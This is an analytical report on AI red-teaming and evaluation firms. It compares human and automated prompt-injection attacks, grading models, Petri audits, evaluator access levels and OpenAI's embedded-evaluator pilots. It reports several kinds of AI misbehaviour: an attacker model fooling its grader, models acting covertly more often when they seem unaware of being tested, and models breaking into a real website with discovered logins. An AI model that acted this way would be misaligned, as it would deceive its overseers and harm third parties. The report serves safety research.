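For a testing firm, each cause has a different remedy. Automation can raise the margin, but it won't reduce a firm's reliance on a few customers. Selling to ordinary businesses makes the firm less dependent on the labs but may take its staff away from frontier models. A multi-year contract with a lab would make revenue more predictable without requiring the firm to change how it tests, but would tie the firm more closely to that lab.

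## Whether automated testing finds what skilled people find

A firm that automates its tests can raise its margin without losing depth only if the software finds what its specialists would have found. Most experiments comparing the two concern prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email, web page or file for an AI agent to read. People were still better at it in 2025, but the best automated attackers had probably overtaken them by mid-2026. The experiments provide much less evidence about new kinds of failure, because the organisers nearly always tell both the people and the software what to look for.

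### People against software in 2024 and 2025

In an early comparison published by Scale AI in 2024, human testers talked to protected models over several turns and got harmful answers to more than 70 percent of a standard set of requests. Automated attacks limited to one turn had succeeded on less than 10 percent against the same defences. The human testers had more turns as well as more skill, so the result doesn't show which advantage mattered. OpenAI noted that automated testers of that period often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that didn't work.

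In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested people and software on the same 29 scenarios. Each scenario combined a model with a published defence, and an attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. The software used one model to write attacks and another to score them, and kept improving the best ones for up to 800 queries per scenario. Between them, the people succeeded in all 29 scenarios, while the software succeeded in 69 percent.

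The human figure counts hundreds of people as one attacker, though, while the software had one run at each scenario. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the software. A customer who hires three consultants gets results closer to these individuals' than to the whole group's.

Automation did better than manual work in a larger but less controlled comparison. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, studied 1,674 users of Crucible, a free site run by their company, Dreadnode, where people practise attacking AI systems. Over 400 days the users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges, each solved by obtaining a hidden code. Users solved 69.5 percent of the challenges on which they used automation, and 47.6 percent of those they attacked only by hand.

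Users chose their own methods, and those who can write an attack script are probably more skilled and more persistent. Automated sessions averaged 472 attempts and manual ones eight. Dreadnode also had to use the timing, volume and content of requests to infer who was automating. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones, but few people would write a script for a challenge they could solve in two minutes. The study is good evidence that scripts help people who can write them, but weaker evidence about how software performs without them.

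AI models have also attacked such challenges unaided. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites AIRTBench, a set of 70 challenges. On the difficult ones, the best models were more than 5,000 times as efficient as human operators, but they solved at most 61 percent overall.

### The stronger attackers of 2026

Gray Swan, an AI security company, supplied the human results for a 2026 comparison between people and automated testing. It ran a three-week competition with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and several labs, offering $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep its reply from revealing this to the user. People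 succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI then took the scenarios from the same competition, removed the human attacks and had a model called GPT-Red write new ones. The company had trained GPT-Red by having it attack other models that were learning to resist it, using about as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios and people in 13 percent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026).

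The human figure is probably too low. Competitors wrote many of the attacks in that dataset against other models, so if OpenAI replayed them on GPT-5.1, people had no chance to adapt them to that model, whereas GPT-Red did. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote a single attack without testing it did about as well as the humans, which also suggests that the human baseline is weak. GPT-Red would probably still do better in a fairer test on these scenarios, because the gap is so wide. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

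GPT-Red also successfully attacked a real product, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then achieved all three of its goals against the live agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. But people had chosen the goals and described the system to it.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 16 AI agents share notes as they attacked seven models in 100 simulated scenarios. The agents had up to 320 attempts per scenario, and an attempt succeeded only if the target took exactly the action the attack called for. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the agents succeeded in at least 90 percent of scenarios against six of the models and in 34 percent against Gemini 4 Argon itself.

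No people took part in that experiment. DeepMind had also switched off Gemini's usual protections, and the actions were not necessarily harmful. A smaller test had the protections on and used malicious goals. In that test, a weaker attacker succeeded in 6 of the 80 scenarios, with 25 attempts at each.

| Study | People | People's success | Software's success | What counted | Cost given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
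| Nasr and colleagues | More than 500 | 100% together, 75% for the best individual | 69% | Agent did the attacker's task | $20,000 in prizes |
| Mulla and colleagues | 1,674 | 47.6% by hand | 69.5% with some automation | User obtained a hidden code | None |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 0.5–8.5% of attempts | Not tested | Usually a harmful action that the reply concealed | $40,000 in prizes |
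| Wallace and colleagues | Attacks from the Gray Swan competition | 13% | 84% | Successful attack on GPT-5.1 | None |
| Kurakin and colleagues | None | Not tested | 34–99% | Exact action the attacker wanted | None |

### Why the results disagree

Some success rates are calculated per attempt and others per scenario. In the Gray Swan competition, people broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5 percent of attempts but in 35 percent of scenarios. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 8.5 and 100 percent. Comparing a human rate per attempt with a software rate per scenario would greatly understate how well people perform relative to software. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes the field's lack of a standard definition of success.

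Adaptive attacks succeed far more often than a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that a stock attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but their adaptive search broke the same model, with no added defence, in 75 percent of scenarios. Attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time against one defence whose developers had reported a 2 percent success rate. A testing product that only reruns saved attacks can confirm that an old flaw is still fixed, but passing those tests is poor evidence that a system will withstand the next attacker.

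The claim that human red-teaming has stopped working has the same weakness, because its evidence comes from replaying old attacks on new models. Kurakin and colleagues write that human red-teaming "may be nearing saturation", because attacks from the Gray Swan competition succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 competition, apart from one that the grader had marked wrongly. These results show that the models have learned to resist what people tried before, but a skilled person with a week to study one of them might do much better.

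Some labs are still paying to find out whether automated testing finds what skilled people find. Gray Swan repeated its competition five times between early 2026 and August, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The lab Reflection and others have since sponsored a three-week public contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in the form customers use.

The length of the conversation matters too. Attacks by competitors in Gray Swan's contest and by DeepMind's agents had to succeed in the target's next turn. That suits software that can try hundreds of versions of one message. GPT-Red has had less training on longer conversations, on images and on getting models to break content rules. People often need many exchanges. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes 20 people who tried to draw harmful content from a model in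 sessions of about 45 minutes. They succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts, which took an average of 6.7 exchanges and as many as 26.

The largest difference is between reaching a stated goal and noticing a failure that nobody had described. In most of these experiments, the organisers chose the goal and where the attack would go. Automated attackers search well under those conditions, but they tend to stay close to what has already worked. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), new attacks resembled earlier successes 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as chance would predict. These attacks were also about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed, which favours repetition even when a customer wants to know about many different flaws.

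People also repeat themselves. In the Gray Swan competition, one person used nearly the same template for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. Software can occasionally find something new. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a class of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 at least 95 percent of the time. However, other researchers found it independently, and the Gray Swan competitors' most successful strategy has the same name.

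### What a stronger attacker changes

How well an automated test finds failures depends on the model that does the attacking. Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks from three weaker Gemini models for 150 attempts in every scenario, but when it attacked itself, the attacks succeeded in 13 percent of scenarios within the same limit. A vendor that used one of the weaker models to save computing would have told its customer that no attack succeeded.

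Stronger attackers also seem to need less help from a library of old attacks. Kurakin and colleagues gave some of their agents a library of strategies that had worked on an earlier Gemini model. With a weaker attacker, the library reduced the target's resistance from 91 to 73 percent. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, it made almost no difference (35 and 34 percent). But resistance fell to 5 percent when the Argon agents started with an empty library and added their own successes. This weakens the argument that a vendor's growing library of attacks gives it a lasting advantage. AI had written the stored strategies, though, and a library written by experts might stay useful longer.

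Attacks on this scale add to the computing costs that already limit the margin on automated testing. At 320 attempts per scenario, one run of DeepMind's 100 scenarios could need 32,000 requests to the target, more than three times the monthly limit on Promptfoo's free tool.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't get it. An outside firm has to build its attacker from publicly available models, which often refuse to attack. So the labs may have the best automated testers for their own models, and outside firms may be more useful for tests that the labs' software does badly.

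### When a model marks the results

Testing at this scale depends on automatic grading. A program can check whether an agent sent a particular email, so DeepMind's results needed no judgement. Most harms are harder to define exactly, so another model has to judge whether they occurred. For the Gray Swan competition, a model scored most agents' replies from 0 to 10 on points such as concealment. The organisers set the pass mark at 7 based on their experience of earlier competitions and did not test it on the new data.

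Grading models can count failed attacks as successes and successful ones as failures, and an automated attacker that learns from the grades may learn to fool the grader. Nasr and colleagues saw their attacker earn high scores by exploiting a known habit of language models without defeating the defence, so they checked every successful attack by hand. Even the simple program that judged their human competitors sometimes failed, and people had to rule on appeals.

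When serious failures are rare, even an automated grader with a low error rate can produce mostly false flags. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 10,000 test conversations contain a serious failure. A grader that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will produce about 109 flags, about 100 of them false. If a specialist needs ten minutes to check each flag, the review will take about 18 hours. Without that review, the customer gets a list that is mostly wrong. The review also won't find the tenth failure, because the grader never flagged it.

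### Petri and automated audits

Automated auditing tools are designed to reproduce longer, less scripted tests. The best known is Petri, which Anthropic released as open source in 2025. A person writes a short instruction about what to investigate. An auditor model then invents a situation, plays the user, makes up the results of any tools the target model tries to use, and can go back and try a different approach. A third model scores the conversation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that Petri's second version has 181 ready-made instructions, so a small team can run a broad set of audits quickly.

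The UK AI Security Institute used Petri to test whether four models would sabotage safety research. Souly, Kirk and colleagues reported in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026) that Petri's scenarios could often be unrealistic without enough guidance. The auditor might invent suspiciously convenient tools, return results that looked fake or behave unlike a real user. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so a clean result from such an audit is weak evidence of safety.

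Fixing this took the institute's researchers a good deal of skilled work. They studied the requests that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sends to its model, rebuilt its tools and wrote detailed instructions for a fictional version of it inside Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the improved scenarios less like a test than the originals in 74 percent of comparisons. On ordinary coding tasks, the model best at telling the simulation from real use did so only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios, partly because such high-stakes requests are unusual.

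People also had to correct the results, because the scores alone were misleading in two ways. The grading model flagged a few conversations as sabotage, but all those the researchers reviewed were false alarms. In other scenarios, the auditor had been told to look for misbehaviour and turned harmless tasks into worrying ones, which caused more refusals.

Other developers have since tried to make audits more realistic by inventing less of the scenario. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits that continue from real coding sessions, and notes that Anthropic similarly used curated internal sessions to test Mythos 5. *ANCHOR* (2026) audits working agents that take real actions in a live environment. On its developers' scale of harm and risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 82.1 with ANCHOR and 13.0 with Petri. ANCHOR's developers ran the comparison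 themselves, but a gap this large suggests that a low score can result from a weak audit rather than a safe model.

A firm can reuse a realistic simulation for many tests, so it could sell one as a product. But the institute's simulation imitates one coding agent, and someone will have to rebuild it to test a hospital's assistant or to keep up with changes in the coding agent.

### The cost of a finding

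None of these studies gives enough data to calculate the cost per distinct serious finding for both people and software. The competitions report only the prize money, and the reports on automated attackers leave out computing costs. The calculation for GPT-Red would also have to include the cost of training it, so its cost per finding would depend on how many models OpenAI tests with it.

The cost of each finding by human testers depends on what counts as a distinct finding. Gray Swan's $40,000 in prizes comes to $4.63 for each successful attack, about $1,000 for each of the 41 scenarios, or $8,000 for each of the five families of attack that worked across models and scenarios with little change. The last figure is about 1,700 times the first. Nasr and colleagues' competition works out at $500 for each of its 40 challenges, all of which people broke.

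Prizes are also much less than wages would be. If Gray Swan's 464 competitors averaged ten hours each (an assumption) and earned Mercor's average of $85 an hour, their time would cost about $394,000, ten times the prize money. The study of stereotyping gives a better idea of the time needed, about 17 minutes per success for its 20 participants, but it didn't compare them with software. For now, the claim that automated red-teaming is cheaper per serious flaw is a reasonable guess.

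### Where experts still help

A lab can now get more successful attacks from software than from people hired to write them in bulk, provided that the goal is clear, a program can check the result, and the target answers in one turn. The lab can then train its next model on those attacks. GPT-5.6 failed on fewer than 4 percent of GPT-Red's attempts in the copied competition. This is a real gain in safety, though the figure comes from OpenAI's own testing, and the company says it will continue with human and third-party red-teaming.

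People remain useful for finding failures that nobody thought to specify. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives the example of GPT-4o, which sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. An automated test for forbidden words would have missed it. The example is from 2024, and a modern model that could listen to thousands of conversations might well notice the same thing, but no published comparison has tested that.

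Experts can also combine knowledge from different fields. When CAISI examined an OpenAI agent, its staff found ordinary software flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. The staff then combined these flaws with an attack on the AI itself and got past several protections about half the time, according to OpenAI. Software that tests only the model would probably miss this kind of attack. Experts may not keep this advantage, though. AI systems are improving quickly at ordinary hacking, and DeepMind's best prompt-injection attacker also scored highest on a separate test of finding software flaws.

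Knowledge of a language or community is harder to replace, because it affects what counts as harm. Appen argues that resistance to GPT-Red may not carry over to other languages or images. Appen has a commercial interest in saying so, but it collected 52,272 harm ratings from native speakers of US English and Mexican Spanish on 363 scenarios. A grading model could later imitate those ratings, but someone would first need to check whether it agreed with the people concerned.

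The best use of experts may be to direct the software. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), 11 people worked with a tool that rewrote their attacks from the viewpoint of different characters. Those who edited the tool's suggestions more tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.79). With so few participants this is weak evidence, and the more successful people may have just been more persistent. A consultancy that worked this way would still bill for skilled hours, but could test more in each one.

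### An experiment that would settle it

A useful trial would give people and software the same systems, access and budget. It could use ten systems, including unreleased frontier models and ordinary business products, and three kinds of tester: specialists without automated attackers, automated attackers without specialists, and specialists directing automated attackers. Each would get $50,000 per system for wages, computing and checking results, so the whole trial would cost $1.5 million before administration. The budget for each system would buy three weeks of a specialist's time at an invented price of $200,000 for twelve person-weeks.

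Engineers would plant some flaws of familiar kinds in every system and tell the testers nothing about them. Testers could also report anything else they thought dangerous. They could use long conversations, images and several languages. A separate panel of experts, who didn't know which reports came from software, would reproduce each failure, merge duplicates and rate its severity.

The main result would be the number of distinct serious failures found per dollar, counted separately for planted flaws and failures the organisers hadn't foreseen. If software matched the specialists on both, a firm could automate its testing without losing much depth. If it matched them only on planted flaws, customers would still need specialists to look for unforeseen failures. The organisers should also follow the systems for a year after release and record any serious failure that all three groups had missed.

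## What deep evaluation requires in time, access and staff

Most experiments that compared people with software began with a finished model. In the deepest evaluations of late 2026, embedded evaluators examine how a developer trains, tests and uses a model before its public release. Software can do some of this work, but the evaluators first need permission to see records and systems that developers normally keep private.

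### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests and reads the replies, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. It also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples. White-box access gives access to the whole computation, including the activations, which are the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it produces a reply.

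| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of its safeguards | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as the methods of internal tests and the safeguards' measured performance | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and the make-up of the training data | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

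Test results can be ambiguous. A model that fails to answer a dangerous question may lack the knowledge, or it may be following an instruction from its developer. An evaluator who can read the instructions, or test a version trained without safeguards, can find out which.

More access also brings more risk for the developer. Outsiders can use word probabilities to work out a model's size, and an evaluator who works for several labs may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, giving evaluators temporary accounts and appointing a staff member to coordinate the work.

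The levels draw on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. They are not based on measurements of how many more faults evaluators find at each level, so the scheme is more useful for describing the access an evaluator had than for predicting what the evaluator will find.

### From less than a week to twenty working days

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators have often had far less. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and some outside evaluators get no access until the model is on sale.

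According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can use public benchmarks and existing attack methods to find obvious weaknesses and get a rough idea of what the model can do. They usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one or repeat a failed run. With 20 days or more, they can do all three and run each test often enough to separate a real effect from chance. The extra time should reduce both false alarms and missed dangers.

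Three specialists working for 20 days put in 12 person-weeks, as in the invented $200,000 engagement, but only three if they have one week. A longer evaluation also takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The developer may keep changing the model during those weeks, in which case the evaluators test a different version from the one customers get. This is less of a problem for an evaluator who follows the model through its training.

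### Why Apollo wants to start during training

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version comes too late. First, a developer's own staff may use a model for months before release, and a misaligned model could do serious harm in that time, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Second, safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Third, models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo points to a 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The problem arose well before outsiders usually test.

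The evidence is strongest on the third reason. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on o3, an OpenAI model whose reasoning sometimes included remarks that it was probably in a test. When researchers deleted those remarks, o3 acted covertly in 24.2 percent of cases, up from 13.2 percent. When they inserted such remarks in a second comparison, the share fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. An evaluator who can only send requests and read replies could not have run either comparison, because both require editing the model's reasoning.

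Reading the reasoning isn't enough either. When Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview with tools that interpret activations, the internal states showed signs that the model suspected a test in 6.5 percent of cases, but it wrote this down in only 0.8 percent. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have access to at least the raw reasoning, the activations, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants outsiders to have any method the developer has for making the model mistake a test for real use.

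These experiments show that access can change the result of an evaluation, but a lab could in principle let outsiders run them remotely. The argument for working inside the company depends more on the first two reasons. A remote test of a model won't show how staff use it or what they do when a monitor raises an alarm.

### The OpenAI pilots

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) attributes the promise to alarm over the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge.

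More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations soon set out what such access should include, in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for the same systems and data that senior employees use for comparable risk assessments, private conversations with staff, and a direct line to the company's board. They also wanted protection from lawsuits and loss of funding after an unwelcome finding. Some of the signatories run organisations that would do these evaluations, including Transluce, so they have an interest in generous terms.

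OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on November 16: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo has the longest assignment with a published length. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If all six work full-time, the assignment will take about 100 person-weeks, compared with two to five for the AI reviews Trail of Bits lists. At the weekly price in the invented red-teaming engagement, Apollo's assignment would cost about $1.7 million.

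Apollo wants to know whether models try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them or their successors. It divides this into four claims that a developer should be able to make:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would notice reasoning that led to it.

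Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that developers need to be confident of all four claims to continue safely. The third is especially hard to establish. If evaluators read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and find no attempt, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If staff had run 10 million sessions, there could still have been up to about 3,000 attempts, even assuming that the evaluators would recognise every one. Software could search all 10 million, but the result would depend on how reliably it spots an attempt, which involves the fourth claim.

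Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

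Transluce has the narrower task of reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce's staff will be able to use a few models, read their raw reasoning and examine many records from earlier training and tests. OpenAI approves the participating staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

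At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce can't publish results about it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them. But given Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, this is a serious gap in what the public will learn.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training by reward), including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

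### Less access than Altman promised

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She wants interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. OpenAI approves in advance the employees whom Apollo may talk to freely. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an employee with something worrying to report might well decide to say nothing.

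On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. If Meinke's description is right, the first report can provide little evidence about whether OpenAI's training in general rewards subversion.

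OpenAI gives a more favourable account, saying that assessors get some of the same internal resources as its own researchers, including source code, training data, saved versions of models and monitoring systems. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, called the access deep and said it covered some of the company's most sensitive tools. The company told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to aim for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

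Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. That seems fair, because outsiders will see training records that few of them have seen before, but employees can still see much more.

### Who pays for the pilots

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, so it has to pay its staff from donations and other income. OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and desks. METR's policy is not to accept funding from AI companies.

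Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price and refuses any payment that depends on the result. Apollo also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Neither OpenAI nor Apollo seems to have disclosed a fee for the pilot.

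The AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows payment as long as it doesn't depend on the findings, but says that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Apollo also tests OpenAI's models before release, so its independence under this standard depends partly on whether that testing counts as other business. If it does, the rule would exclude Apollo, one of the few organisations with experience of testing for scheming.

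### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Some safety questions concern what a person can do with a model's help, and full access to the model isn't enough to answer them. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted practical tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic material.

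Only 5.2 percent of the people with AI and 6.6 percent of those without it completed the core tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8 percent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. Models already scored well on written biology tests at the time, so those scores were a poor guide to how much the models would help a beginner in the lab.

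Even 153 people is a small sample for this question. With about 76 in each group, a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 to about 22 percent. It would usually miss a doubling, which would take about 640 participants to detect with the same reliability. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. It also provides little evidence about later models, several of which labs had released by the time the paper came out.

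A company could reuse the laboratory, the instructions and the scoring for another trial, and a marketplace like Mercor could perhaps find the participants. But the cells would take just as long to grow, and each trial would need new beginners because the previous group would have learned from taking part.

### Which stages could become a product

Apollo's four claims apply to any lab, so a firm can reuse them instead of choosing new questions for each customer. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building evaluations around claims that evidence can support or refute. The evaluator still has to decide what would count as evidence against a claim for a particular model. The evaluator can use AI to suggest possibilities, but has to defend the choice to the lab and the public.

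Evaluators gain access mostly by negotiating with labs. Standard terms such as AEF-1 could shorten the negotiation by weeks, as could the three access levels if labs and evaluators adopted them. Software can manage expiring accounts and log who opened which file, but the lab still decides whether to let people in, and in Transluce's case it also vets each person. Evaluators can't automate those decisions, though laws on outside audits could reduce the lab's discretion.

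A firm can standardise test-building more easily when the risk is familiar and it can reuse an earlier simulation. AI can write much of the code, but a small mistake can have serious effects. OpenAI reports that in one outside test of its models, the evaluators told the models to break into a simulated target and said the models had no internet access. The models did have access because someone had misconfigured the environment, and the target's made-up name matched a real web address. A model broke into the real site, and Irregular's investigation found that it also used login details it had discovered there. A firm can routinely check for internet access and for target names that match real addresses, but it still needs people to look for mistakes it hasn't anticipated.

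Running the test is the easiest stage to automate. Once the environment works, a computer can repeat the task thousands of times, run it on other models and save the records. The exceptions are trials with human participants and experiments on a model's activations, which require special access from the lab.

Much of the skilled work is interpreting the results. An agent that fails to mention a missing file may be deceptive, confused or badly instructed. OpenAI points out that the software around a model affects how the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes, so a poor score may reflect the set-up more than the model. It advises evaluators to state which claim a set-up was designed to test. A standard report can require that statement, and a grading model can sort the records, but people still have to check for false alarms like those in the UK AI Security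 Institute's sabotage tests. An embedded evaluator can also ask the engineer who changed the training why they did it.

Only part of the follow-up can be automated. A computer can rerun a failed test after every repair, as Promptfoo's customers already do. But if an evaluator finds that training rewards deception, the lab may have to change its reward signals and retrain the model, and the evaluator then has to judge whether the behaviour has gone or the model has learned to hide it. People on both sides also have to handle disputes over redactions and access, which in Transluce's pilot can go as far as the board's committee.

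### What shared tools leave for experts

Supporters of automation can reply that software doesn't have to do every stage to make evaluations deeper. Inspect, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute, saves organisations from each having to write and maintain similar code. A researcher supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a way to score the results. Inspect then runs the test on the chosen models and keeps the records. Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, helps researchers search long records for patterns they would struggle to find by reading. Transluce can use some of its own tools in the OpenAI pilot, where it will have far more records than a small team could read in six weeks.

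This is a strong argument, especially for short evaluations, because a team with five days and a working framework can spend all five on the model. The tools also make it easier for another group to repeat a test and check the result. But they may give many evaluators the same blind spots, because people tend to run the tests that their software makes easy.

Free tools also compete with firms that want software margins. Inspect covers much of the work of running tests, the stage that would be easiest to sell as a product. A firm can still charge for support, security and convenience, as Promptfoo does, but not much for the basic function.

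Suppose the twelve person-weeks in the invented $200,000 engagement consist of one for choosing the question, one for access, four for building, two for running, three for interpretation and one for follow-up. Suppose also that shared tools eliminate the running time and half the building time, and that computing costs double to $20,000. The remaining eight weeks cost $60,000, so the gross margin rises from 50 to 60 percent. To reach 80 percent, the firm would have to cut labour to less than three weeks, which is less than interpretation alone takes.

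The firm could instead spend the four saved weeks reading more records and interviewing more of the lab's staff. Its margin would then fall to 45 percent, because its wage bill would stay the same and its computing bill would rise. The customer would get a deeper evaluation for the same price, but investors who judged the firm by its gross margin would see a decline.

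## Who pays for testing and what they ask for

Extra expert time lowers a firm's margin only if the customer doesn't pay for it. In the invented engagement, the deeper evaluation cost $110,000 in labour and computing and sold for $200,000. To earn the 60 percent margin of the shorter version, the firm would have to charge $275,000, so the customer would pay an extra $75,000 for four more weeks of reading records and interviewing staff. Whether a customer would agree depends on what it wants from a test and whether it can recognise a good one.

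| | Frontier labs | Companies deploying AI | Governments, and firms with legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they buy | Tests of unreleased models, reviews of their own methods, data on users' preferences | Monitoring and automated attacks, often within a larger security product | Their own testing teams, outside evaluations, compliance audits |
| How often | Mostly around releases | Continuously | Yearly in Illinois, for each riskier model in the EU |
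| How they judge quality | Their own specialists read the methods | Pass rates, ease of set-up, later failures | Testers' qualifications, access and documents |

### Labs can recognise depth but often get it free

Labs are the best-informed buyers of testing because they employ people who do the same work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside help. Independent teams run their own tests on early versions of a model, reviewers check OpenAI's methods, and specialists such as biologists try the model on realistic tasks from their fields. OpenAI also tried to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and retrain. Outside reviewers examined that work over several weeks, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response.

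Donors and taxpayers pay for some of the deepest tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys labs' safety practices, that it had worked with the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular). METR refuses payment from AI companies, so probably only Apollo and Pattern Labs charged a fee. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, but some decline. A commercial firm that wants to charge more for deeper testing has to compete with testers who charge nothing. But the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, reports that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. This scarcity should help a good firm raise its price.

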